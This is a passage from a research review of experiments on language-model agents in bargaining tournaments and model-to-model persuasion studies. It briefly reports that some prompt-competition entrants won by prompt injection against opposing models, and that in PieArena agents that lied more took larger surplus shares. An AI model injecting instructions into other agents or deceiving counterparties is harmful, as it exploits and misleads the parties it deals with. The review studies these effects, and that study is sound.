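*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining (2025)* found that two smaller models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini, also created less value than human players and larger models such as GPT-4o in a game about trading coloured chips. About 90% of their offers exchanged one chip for one other chip. They rarely proposed trades that would lose them money or gain them much, and better prompts helped only slightly. Yet Gemini-2.5-Flash did very well on supply contracts, and o4-mini was among the best at haggling over consumer goods, so a model's ability to create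 value evidently depends on the kind of deal.

### Dividing value within one family

Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini to measure how much a stronger agent takes from a weaker one, which self-play cannot show. Swapping the two models' roles moved the split by about 17 points, which gives the stronger model an advantage of about 8.5 points in either role.

GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller and $824 as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 and $562. GPT-5.2 also took slightly longer to settle when it was selling (2.46 rounds compared with 2.03), and Liang and Xu conclude that it got better terms by holding out. The mixed pairs realised as much of the surplus as pairs of equal models, so almost everything the weaker agent lost went to the stronger one.

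### Why patience explained most of the variation in division

Liang and Xu next asked which features of a negotiation best accounted for its result. They fitted a regression to the 1,998 self-play agreements in which neither side lost money, using four factors: model tier, the pair of discount factors, the level of demand and which side made the first offer. They then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the regression's R², the fraction of the variation in results that the factors together account for, among the four factors. A factor's contribution to R² can depend on the order in which the factors are added, so this method averages the contribution over every possible order.

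The four factors accounted for 7.1% of the variation in efficiency, and model tier supplied 66% of that. They accounted for 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share of the surplus, of which patience supplied 90% (about 14% of the total variation) and tier 8%. The provider may account for some of the remaining 85%. It was not among the four factors, but the buyer's share in self-play ranged from 37.9% for one flagship model to 91.4% for another.

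The experiment's design partly explains patience's large lead. The discount factors ranged widely, from 0.4 to 0.9, and the prompts told each agent both values and exactly how delay would reduce its payoff. Relative patience also determines the split in Rubinstein's formula. Model tier had no comparable chance to matter, because both agents in self-play come from the same tier. The 8% therefore reflects differences between how two flagship models and two baseline models split the surplus, not the effect of a capability gap between opponents.

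The pairings of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini give a fairer comparison. In these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was the impatient side to about 67% when the seller was. This difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point change from swapping the models. Setting an agent's patience in the prompt may therefore affect the split more than buying a better model, at least when the other side knows how patient the agent is.

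Even so, the models responded to patience much less than the equilibrium predicts. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but in self-play the buyer got 40%. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 71% instead of the predicted 91% or so. A moderate disadvantage in patience had no visible effect. Buyers with a discount factor of 0.7 facing sellers with 0.9 got 51%, the same as buyers who were as patient as their sellers, although the equilibrium gives them only about 25%.

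### Provider profiles

When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, exchanging the roles moved the buyer's share by 7.3 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11.3 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and 17.8 for Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. The largest of these swings is about as big as the one between OpenAI's flagship and its mid-tier model, even though all three are flagships. Putting the cross-play and self-play results together shows where the differences come from. Each cell gives the buyer's surplus share:

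| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. GPT-5.2 was the worst buyer throughout, but it sold about as well as Gemini-3-Pro. When buying from Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max got 61% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 got 43%. When selling to Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max got 21% and GPT-5.2 got 46%, so no single measure of general ability could predict both results.

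Liang and Xu name Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest cross-family buyer, with an average of 66.7%. That average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the easiest seller in the group, while Qwen3-Max's own buyer average does not, because it could not buy from itself in cross-play. Gemini-3-Pro's main strength was doing fairly well as both buyer and seller.

Qwen3-Max's uneven results may reflect how quickly it settled as a seller. It took 4.1 to 4.7 rounds to reach agreement when buying from another company's model, but only 2.2 to 2.4 when selling to one. As a seller, it tended to answer offers with a modest markup over cost. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering costs. Some value was also lost when Qwen3-Max sold. Efficiency was 91.9% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro, compared with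 more than 98% when either of them sold to it.

These profiles do not depend on persuasive language. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, Qwen3-Max's buyer share in self-play barely changed, from 91.4% to 91.0%. The providers also ranked in the same order when the prompt no longer mentioned discounting. Weaker models were less consistent. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini bargained without messages, the buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 64.1%, and doubling the retail price to $120 raised it to 67.1%. For GPT-5.2, neither change moved the share by more than three points.

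A profile could come from training data, training rewards or safety tuning, and the experiments cannot show which. The buyer and seller prompts were also worded differently, so part of a model's apparent preference for one role may come from the wording. The profiles are specific to particular model versions and may change with the next release.

### Bargaining power that agents do not use

*LLM Rationalis?* examined whether models detect how strong their bargaining position is. In its house sale, the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People given the same task settled at a median of $230,000, which split the $10,000 difference evenly. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against themselves 100 times. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000. The median was $226,300 for o4-mini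 and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

The experimenters then changed the stories in the prompts but not the price limits. A strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with other houses to choose from, and a weak one had young children and no other leads. When the prompts included details of the house, three of the four models reached the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. The fourth, o4-mini, had a median price of $226,300 as a strong seller and $235,000 as a weak one, the opposite of what one would expect. Only GPT-4.1-mini paid noticeably less as a strong buyer than as a weak one, $230,000 against $233,800.

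Some of this behaviour is defensible. The buyer prompts gave $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that opened there may have been following instructions. As in the lamp sale, a modest alternative need not affect the price. But urgency should affect it, and the models mostly ignored that too.

*LLM Rationalis?* also concludes that better models are not better at bargaining, but its evidence is too narrow to support this, since the four models tested were all small, came from one company, and never played each other. Liang and Xu's models did react to bargaining power when the prompt expressed it as a discount factor in a payoff formula. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, pairs of flagship models also came closer to the equilibrium than pairs of baseline models. Models may therefore find it easier to use an advantage stated in numbers than one they must infer from a story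 about a growing family.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy (2026)* found that, in negotiations over several issues, agents often worked out their partner's preferences accurately and early. But they did not reliably use this knowledge to make trades, such as conceding a point the partner cared about in return for one they cared about themselves. The experimenters also had agents write down what they would give and what they would ask for, and concluded that the lack of such a structure was not what had held the agents back.

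### Whether the gain grows steadily with the gap

To test whether each increase in ability wins an agent slightly more of the surplus, an experiment must match agents of several ability levels against the same opponent. Preferably, the agents use models from one family and each plays both roles. Few experiments meet these conditions.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to showing that the weaker side gets a worse deal as the capability gap widens. Besides the tournament among six sizes of Qwen2.5 described earlier, they ran each size against DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, and larger models again generally got better deals. Basic competence probably explains some of the improvement among the smallest models.

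Their smaller comparison with DeepSeek-R1 shows that successive model upgrades need not bring equal gains. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B improved the discount by about two points in either role. Moving from Qwen2.5-14B to DeepSeek-R1 improved it by another five points for a seller but only one for a buyer. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because each pairing had 39 negotiations, but a buyer already close to the best available discount has little to gain from a better model.

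Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against two fixed buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The contracts had seven to ten terms. The parties valued some of these differently, so they could gain by trading one for another. Each seller took part in 1,152 negotiations. A deal scored between 0 and 1, depending on how good it was for the seller, and no deal scored −0.3.

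Before any special training, the models with 2.3 billion, 4.5 billion, 12 billion and 31 billion effective parameters scored about 0.42, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. Larger models did better, but the pattern looks more like a threshold than a steady climb, since almost all of the improvement came between 4.5 billion and 12 billion. Tabacof and Joglekar cannot attribute that jump to size alone because the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones.

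Other results seem relevant but come from models negotiating with copies of themselves, so they do not measure a capability gap. Liang and Xu tested three sizes of Qwen3, each paired only with itself. As size increased, efficiency rose from 94.1% to 96.1% and 98.7%, while irrational contracts fell from 5.4% to 1.7% and zero. This shows that better pairs create more value, but not how much one side can take from the other. Their test of reasoning effort has the same limitation. GPT-5.2 reached agreement faster when it reasoned more, but the split did not change significantly. Both sides were reasoning more, so any advantage could have cancelled out.

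Self-play can make a weaker model look like the better choice. At the $120 retail price, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned an average of $3,349 on deals that were profitable for both sides, while GPT-5.2 buyers earned $2,059. Liang and Xu take this as a sign that a more capable buyer does not always earn more. But the GPT-4o-mini buyers faced GPT-4o-mini sellers, which may have been easy to bargain down. A GPT-5.2 buyer might have earned even more from the same sellers.

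The pairing of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini measures only one capability gap, so it shows that the stronger model gained but not how the gain varies with the size of the gap. Comparisons across companies include more models, but those models have no clear order of strength. Qwen3-Max, for example, finished first as a buyer and last as a seller.

General ability also stopped predicting the result near the top of the range that Tabacof and Joglekar tested. They ran two frontier models as sellers too, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which anyone can download, scored 0.525. The comparison is not exact, because the frontier models used different generation settings and sometimes faced copies of themselves.

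## Tournaments and ratings of negotiating agents

General ability does not always predict how well an agent bargains, so several research teams have measured bargaining directly by having many agents negotiate with one another and rating them on the results.

### How a rating works

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the formula for the higher-rated player's expected score is

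1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. An agent rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical step size of 20, the higher-rated agent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss.

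The formula assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so a given rating lead must imply the same odds against every opponent. A 200-point lead corresponds to odds of about 3.2 to 1. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A's odds against C must be 10 to 1, an expected score of 91%. Results that form a cycle violate this assumption. If A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C and C scores 76% against A, the best-fitting ratings are all equal, and the formula wrongly predicts a score of 50% in every pairing.

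Roles cause a similar problem. Suppose two agents each win 90% of their games against the other as the buyer and 10% as the seller. Their ratings will be equal, so each agent's predicted chance of winning is 50%, which is wrong for every game they play.

Liang and Xu paired three flagship models with one another. Averaged over the buyer and seller roles, Gemini-3-Pro took 5.65 percentage points more than half the surplus from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 took 3.65 points more than half from Qwen3-Max. If these leads add up, Gemini-3-Pro should have taken 9.3 points more than half from Qwen3-Max, and it took 8.9. A single scale of bargaining strength therefore fits the averages well, even though Qwen3-Max was the best buyer and the worst seller of the three. With only three models, this is weak evidence that cycles are rare.

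Elo ratings have two further drawbacks for bargaining. They depend on the order of the games, and if any share above half counts as a win, an agent that keeps 51% of the surplus gets the same credit as one that keeps 95%.

### PieArena

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, built a rating system that uses the exact surplus share. The team, most of whom work at Yale University, adapted its scenarios from negotiation courses for MBA students. It used three of them to rank models:

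- In *Service Quote*, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a single price.
- In *Hire Talent*, a recruiter and a candidate agree on terms such as salary, bonus, start date and location.
- In *IP License*, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus due only if a regulator approves the invention.

The licensing scenario tests whether agents can create surplus from a disagreement. Suppose the firm puts the chance of approval at 10% and the inventor puts it at 60%. A $1 million bonus paid on approval then costs the firm $100,000 in expectation and is worth $600,000 to the inventor, so both gain by moving money from the upfront payment to the bonus.

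The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13, mainly by testing whether each could walk away when no good deal existed and complete a complicated deal when one did. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. Every pair of models played each scenario six times in each role assignment, and the researchers balanced which side spoke first.

The rating formula is close to Elo's, but it predicts a share of the surplus instead of a chance of winning:

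expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + f + r)))

Here a and b are the two agents' skill ratings, f is the effect of speaking first or second, and r is the advantage of the agent's role in that scenario. If f and r are zero, a skill lead of 0.5 gives an expected share of 62%. The researchers fitted all the results at once, so the order of the games did not affect the estimates.

The role adjustment was large. In *Service Quote*, an agent in one of the two roles got about 62% of the surplus against an equally skilled opponent. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage there, of about four points, although the first proposer gains in Rubinstein's model. The two results are not quite comparable, since an agent can speak first without naming a price.

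Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested the formula on negotiations left out of the fitting. Its predictions missed the actual surplus share by an average of 13.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 for Elo, so its prediction for any one deal can still be far off. The formula also cannot represent a cycle, and because it applies the same role adjustment to every model, it still cannot describe a model that buys much better than it sells.

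GPT-5 clearly won at price haggling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 did poorly. In scenarios with several terms to negotiate, the leading models were too close to rank from the data.

### Whether the scaffold helped weaker models more

The researchers then gave the models a scaffold with two parts. The first tracks the negotiation and tries to infer what the other side wants, and the second sets goals and tactics for each round. They call it a shared-intentionality scaffold, after the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how people cooperate by forming joint goals.

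To measure the scaffold's effect on creating surplus, they had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of the best possible surplus that the pair realised. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the fraction of the shortfall that the scaffold removed.

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 25% |
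| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 22% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 84.2% | 93.4% | 58% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 81.4% | 89.1% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 43% |

Models with lower starting scores gained more, partly because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had little room to improve. But the other six models also removed a larger fraction of their shortfall (last column). A low starting score does not necessarily mean low general ability. Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model, gained about as much as Gemini-2.5-Flash.

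The tournament gave a similar result when all the models had the scaffold. In the scenarios with several terms, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th, while Claude Opus 4.5, already near the top in competitive play, gained less. The scaffold therefore narrowed the gap in bargaining performance. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, by contrast, writing down possible trades did not solve the agents' problem. The *PieArena* scaffold also plans each round.

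The scaffold made some weaker models worse at arithmetic. In the scenarios with several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of accurate calculations fell from 80.0% to 56.8% and Grok-3-mini's from 80.6% to 62.5%, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 100%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra notes overloaded models that already had long instructions and transcripts to process.

### Comparison with trained people

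Business students at the end of a negotiation course provided a human baseline. In the job-offer scenario from the table, 23 pairs of students realised 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, and several models did significantly worse. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students.

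Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5 over the price of a property. GPT-5 kept 60.3% of the surplus across 68 negotiations, but it was always the buyer. This split does not prove that GPT-5 was more skilled, because in the similar *Service Quote* scenario, the favourable role alone gave an agent about 62% of the surplus against an equal opponent.

A second, fairer comparison assigned roles at random. Students who had just been coached for this type of negotiation faced GPT-5 with the scaffold in *Hire Talent*. In 40 balanced sessions, the students kept 53.8% of the surplus, which is not significantly different from half. GPT-5 was therefore competitive with trained students, but this comparison did not show that it was better.

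### Yale's 15,000 negotiations

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* publicised a Yale study of five leading models but did not name the models or the winner. The description matches the round robin by Bergemann and colleagues, in which five models played 15,000 negotiations. The round robin is separate from *PieArena*, which rated 13 models in different scenarios, although the *PieArena* paper acknowledges Bergemann and a co-author.

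OpenAI's o3 won in both roles. Each score below is the surplus share multiplied by the deal rate:

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% | 37.9% |

The top two models ranked the same as buyers and as sellers, so a single number describes them fairly well. It describes the others less well, because DeepSeek-V3 was third as a buyer and last as a seller, and Gemini-2.5-Flash was last as a buyer but almost level with GPT-4.1 as a seller.

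Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success to price discrimination, charging each buyer close to the most that buyer will pay. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other models opened at around twice theirs. It then gave up more of its remaining margin per round than any other seller, which let it close 95.6% of the available deals. It made large concessions only to firm buyers. o3 kept 67.7% of the surplus when selling to itself and 88.4% when selling to Gemini-2.5-Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest.

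As a buyer, o3 conceded the least and pushed weaker sellers below their limits. When no mutually beneficial deal existed, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5%. As a seller, o3 never did so when the buyer was also o3.

The explanation fits o3 but not the whole ranking. Gemini-2.5-Pro opened at about the same multiple as GPT-4.1, but as a seller it kept 72.6% of the surplus, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4.1. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly and lost more deals, so there was more than one way to do well. The prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the tournament may have partly measured how well each model applied good advice. Testing whether o3's high opening caused its success would require changing its opening price while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same.

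### The same model with different prompts

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent used the same model, which removed differences between models. According to MIT's Sloan School of Management, the entrants came from more than 40 countries and their agents completed over 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with many terms.

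Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warm agents consistently got better outcomes. Dominance had mixed effects, since aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they made a deal but reached an impasse more often. For example, an agent that keeps 70% of the surplus when it makes a deal, but does so in only 60% of negotiations, would average 42% of the surplus, while one that keeps 50% and makes a deal 95% of the time would average 47.5%.

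This is consistent with the Yale result because an agent can ask a very high price in a friendly way, and o3 made up for its high opening prices by conceding afterwards.

Two technical strategies were also highly effective. Some prompts told the agent to reason in writing before it replied, a method called chain of thought. Others used prompt injection, in which an agent sends text that the opposing model mistakes for an instruction. An agent that wins this way has exploited a security flaw, so its score doesn't show that it bargains well, and its advantage could disappear when the opponent's developer fixes the flaw.

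All entrants used the same model, so its capability cannot explain why some of them won. It is less clear why warmth was associated with success, because entrants chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better instructions in other ways. The competition also does not show that prompts matter more than models. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) varied both and found that the model made more difference.

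### Language models against simpler programs

Tournaments usually include only language models, so they cannot show whether a principal would do better with an ordinary program. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) compared language models with ordinary programs in a simulated freight market. Every shipper with goods to move bargained with every carrier for up to 12 turns. An algorithm then matched shippers with carriers based on the agreed prices, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

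One study tested nine openly available language models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model competed for business alongside three programs. The first follows a fixed rule, halving its concession each time. The second, an optimiser, uses the opponent's previous offers to predict the next one and chooses the price with the best expected result. The third learned to imitate the optimiser.

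The language models did significantly worse than the optimiser or its imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. Against the fixed rule, they lost 10 comparisons and won 4, with 4 inconclusive. All four wins came in the carrier role, where the rule lost money. Two of the winning models did better than the rule largely because they failed to get work, and an unmatched carrier scored zero instead of taking a loss. In the shipper role, the rule beat eight of the nine models.

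The effect of size depended on the role and the model family. The table shows the average result in dollars, as margin for carriers and profit for shippers:

| Family and role | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, carrier | −18.1 | −113.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, carrier | −63.6 | −136.0 | −20.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, carrier | −64.6 | −87.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama, shipper | 2.7 | 548.6 | 1,264.1 |
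| Qwen, shipper | 462.5 | 406.9 | 908.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, shipper | 379.8 | 584.9 | 3.8 |

The largest Llama and Qwen models were the best in their families in both roles. Llama's largest model earned more as a shipper than any of the programs, whose averages ran from $1,118 to $1,163, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest DeepSeek model got work in only 2.5% of its negotiations because it usually exceeded the 90-second reply limit. It was too big for the memory of the researchers' graphics card, so this result reflects their hardware more than the model's bargaining ability.

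The middle-sized models were the worst carriers in all three families. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues say this is because the smallest models often failed to win work, which scored zero instead of a loss. That explains only part of the difference, because the middle-sized models also lost more per job. Dividing each model's average by the share of negotiations in which it found work gives losses of about $90 to $136 per job for the middle-sized models and $48 to $80 for the smallest.

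The programs had some advantages. The language models dealt with four programs on the other side of the market, and the imitator had learned from negotiations against the same kinds of opponent. The optimiser considered the progress of its other negotiations, while each language model's prompt contained the history of only one. Agents exchanged only prices, so the language models could not use persuasion. None of the language models was a frontier model in 2026. The experiment shows that a small specialised program can beat a much larger general model at a narrow task, but a stronger model might reverse the result.

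### How the ranking depends on the field

Even a clear winner may rank lower when the market changes. In the main freight tournament, which included only programs, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues varied the number of agents on each side. A carrier program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) earned the most when carriers were scarce and got work 84% of the time. When shippers were scarce, it fell to fifth and got work only 16% of the time. Its training rewarded good prices in isolated negotiations, so it never learned to compete with other carriers for a job.

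A language model's average result also depends on its mix of opponents. A round robin gives every opponent equal weight, but real customers may mostly use one or two popular models. In the Yale tournament, o3 would average about 84% of the surplus as a seller if four-fifths of its buyers were Gemini-2.5-Flash and the rest were o3, and about 72% if the proportions were reversed.

An agent may also win because of quirks in the test. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe MiCRO, a simple strategy that does not model its opponent. It outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of a long-running competition for negotiation software by exploiting regularities in the competition's scenarios.

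The dollar value of a tournament lead also depends on how far apart the buyer's and seller's limits are. As a seller, o3 kept 19.3 percentage points more of the surplus than GPT-4.1. That would be worth $3.86 on the lamp with limits of $40 and $60, but only 39 cents if the limits were $2 apart. Because experimenters choose these limits, their averages cannot show how much a principal with a weaker agent would lose in a real market. The principal might also avoid some of the loss by going to another seller, which is impossible when a tournament fixes the pairings.

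One-off games also leave out the effects of a bad reputation. In *PieArena*, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the surplus, as did agents that received worse reputation scores from a judge model. In a market where the same agents meet repeatedly, this behavior could lose them future deals.

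## Persuasion and debate experiments between models

Negotiating agents also argue, and what an agent gains by arguing depends on how well it persuades and how easily its counterpart is persuaded. If general ability improved both persuasion and resistance to it, a capability gap would help the stronger agent both as persuader and as target. To test this, an experiment has to pair many persuaders with many targets and score each model separately in the two roles.

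*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* tested persuasion between models in 2024, using eight models and 100 moral dilemmas. The models differed far more in susceptibility than in persuasive skill. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, the two easiest to persuade, changed their chosen action in almost half of the dilemmas. The largest models were the hardest to persuade, but the study could not establish a general link between size and susceptibility, partly because the size of Claude 3 Haiku, the most susceptible model, is unknown.

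### Separate rankings for persuaders and targets

Bozdag and colleagues ran a larger comparison using 961 matters of opinion, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 misconceptions, such as the idea that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach. The persuader argues for each claim, whatever its own view. It gets one message in the short version and up to four in the long version, and the target scores its agreement again after each message. A target's opening statement on a claim is the same for every persuader, so no persuader starts from an easier position.

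Larger models were generally better persuaders. Llama-3.3-70B was the most persuasive, with GPT-4o close behind, and both were about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, doing about as well as the bigger models with a single message. The ranking hardly changed between opinions and misconceptions, or between short and long conversations.

The ranking of targets was much less stable. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o was the hardest model to persuade with one message, but in longer conversations it was persuaded more than GPT-4o-mini. On misconceptions, the GPT models were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant model. Llama-3.3-70B was the best persuader, but it was also the easiest model to persuade in the one-message test. Being good at persuading therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to persuade, although some models are both. In a later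 test with newer models, Bozdag and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini was the most effective persuader and the hardest to persuade.

A capable target can also shift the persuader's position. When the claim was a misconception, weaker persuaders sometimes drifted towards the target's correct view and began defending a softer version of the claim. The target then reported agreement because it agreed with the softer version. When the experimenters restated the original claim and asked for a final score, agreement dropped sharply.

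Even the final score can be misleading. In one conversation, Llama-3.3-70B reported complete support for the watermelon claim, saying it could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a humorous exaggeration. Bozdag and colleagues checked the final scores on misconceptions against a multiple-choice question that told the target to judge the claim exactly as stated. The two answers were on the same side in 98% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-4o, but only 69% for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of the reported difference in resistance between GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B may therefore come from how Llama interpreted the claims.

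Weak targets also add noise to the measurements. The experimenters asked five models for their opinions five more times. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score matched its most frequent answer in only 16% of cases, compared with 57% to 75% for the other four. A target with such unstable opinions can report a different score after a conversation even if the persuader had no effect.

### One message compared with several rounds

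Cheng and You tested seven persuaders against one fixed target, Llama-3.1-8B. The target rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the persuader had either one round or three. The table gives the average number of points by which the target moved towards the claim:

| Persuader | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
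| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasion improves with model size, but parameter count alone seems to explain little. The larger of the two Llama models has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, yet gained only 0.02 points more in either format. The big gains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which differ from the small models in much more than size.

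Most of the difference between persuaders appeared only when they could send more than one message. DeepSeek-R1 moved the target by less than a quarter of a point in one round but by 1.27 points in three, perhaps because a persuader in a conversation can answer objections. Larger models' messages also became less alike from round to round, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a persuader can vary its messages without responding to the target.

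Cheng and You also set DeepSeek-R1 against two other targets of about the same size, and tested a much smaller persuader, Llama-3.2-3B, against all three. Putting those results side by side shows how much of a persuader's success depends on its target:

| Target | Llama-3.2-3B, one round | DeepSeek-R1, one round | Llama-3.2-3B, three rounds | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
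| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.81 |

Mistral-7B moved 1.21 points after one round with the 3-billion-parameter model, far more than Llama-3.1-8B moved after one round with DeepSeek-R1. In one-round tests, DeepSeek-R1's gain varied by 1.25 points across the three targets, while the seven persuaders in the first table differed by only 0.22 points against the same target. After three rounds, the spread was larger across persuaders (1.04 points) than across targets (0.75 points). A one-message experiment is therefore likely to suggest that the persuader's strength hardly matters.

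The gain from using a stronger persuader also varied with the target. Over three rounds, replacing Llama-3.2-3B with DeepSeek-R1 added 1.06 points against Llama-3.1-8B, 0.47 against Mistral-7B and 0.26 against Qwen2.5-7B. All three targets are small models from 2024, so these figures do not measure how much a strong persuader gains against a strong target.

Training can narrow the gap between persuaders. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to reward Llama-3.2-3B for persuading Llama-3.1-8B. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 0.42 that a model more than twice its size achieved without this training. Against Mistral-7B, which it had not faced in training, its gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that larger models generally persuade better, but that targeted training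 significantly improves smaller ones. A model's price or tier may therefore be a poor guide to the persuasiveness of a specialised agent built on it.

### Reasoning, and text that looks like reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects both the model that persuades and the model being persuaded. They paired seven models, three of which could run with reasoning on or off. In each pair, one model (the target) answered a question, the other (the persuader) sent one message arguing for a different answer, and the target answered again. On factual questions, they kept only cases where the target's first answer was right, so the persuader always argued for a wrong one.

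Targets that did worse on a mathematics benchmark were persuaded more often, while the persuader's rank on that benchmark mattered much less. But each persuader sent only one message, and Cheng and You's results suggest that the persuaders would have differed more in longer conversations.

When a persuader sent its reasoning along with its argument, the share of targets that adopted its answer on factual questions rose by 21 percentage points on average. When the persuader reasoned but sent only its argument, the share fell by 8.7 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Targets that reasoned before answering were less likely to accept a wrong answer, by 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning.

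The 21-point increase does not show that the reasoning was good. Zhao and colleagues replaced the persuader's reasoning with other text and measured how often the target adopted its answer:

| Text sent with the argument | Targets persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
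| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding increased persuasiveness about four-fifths as much as real reasoning did, and repeating the conclusion increased it more than reasoning. Content still had some effect, since another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning, probably by contradicting it. But a weak persuader could apparently get much of a strong one's effect just by writing more.

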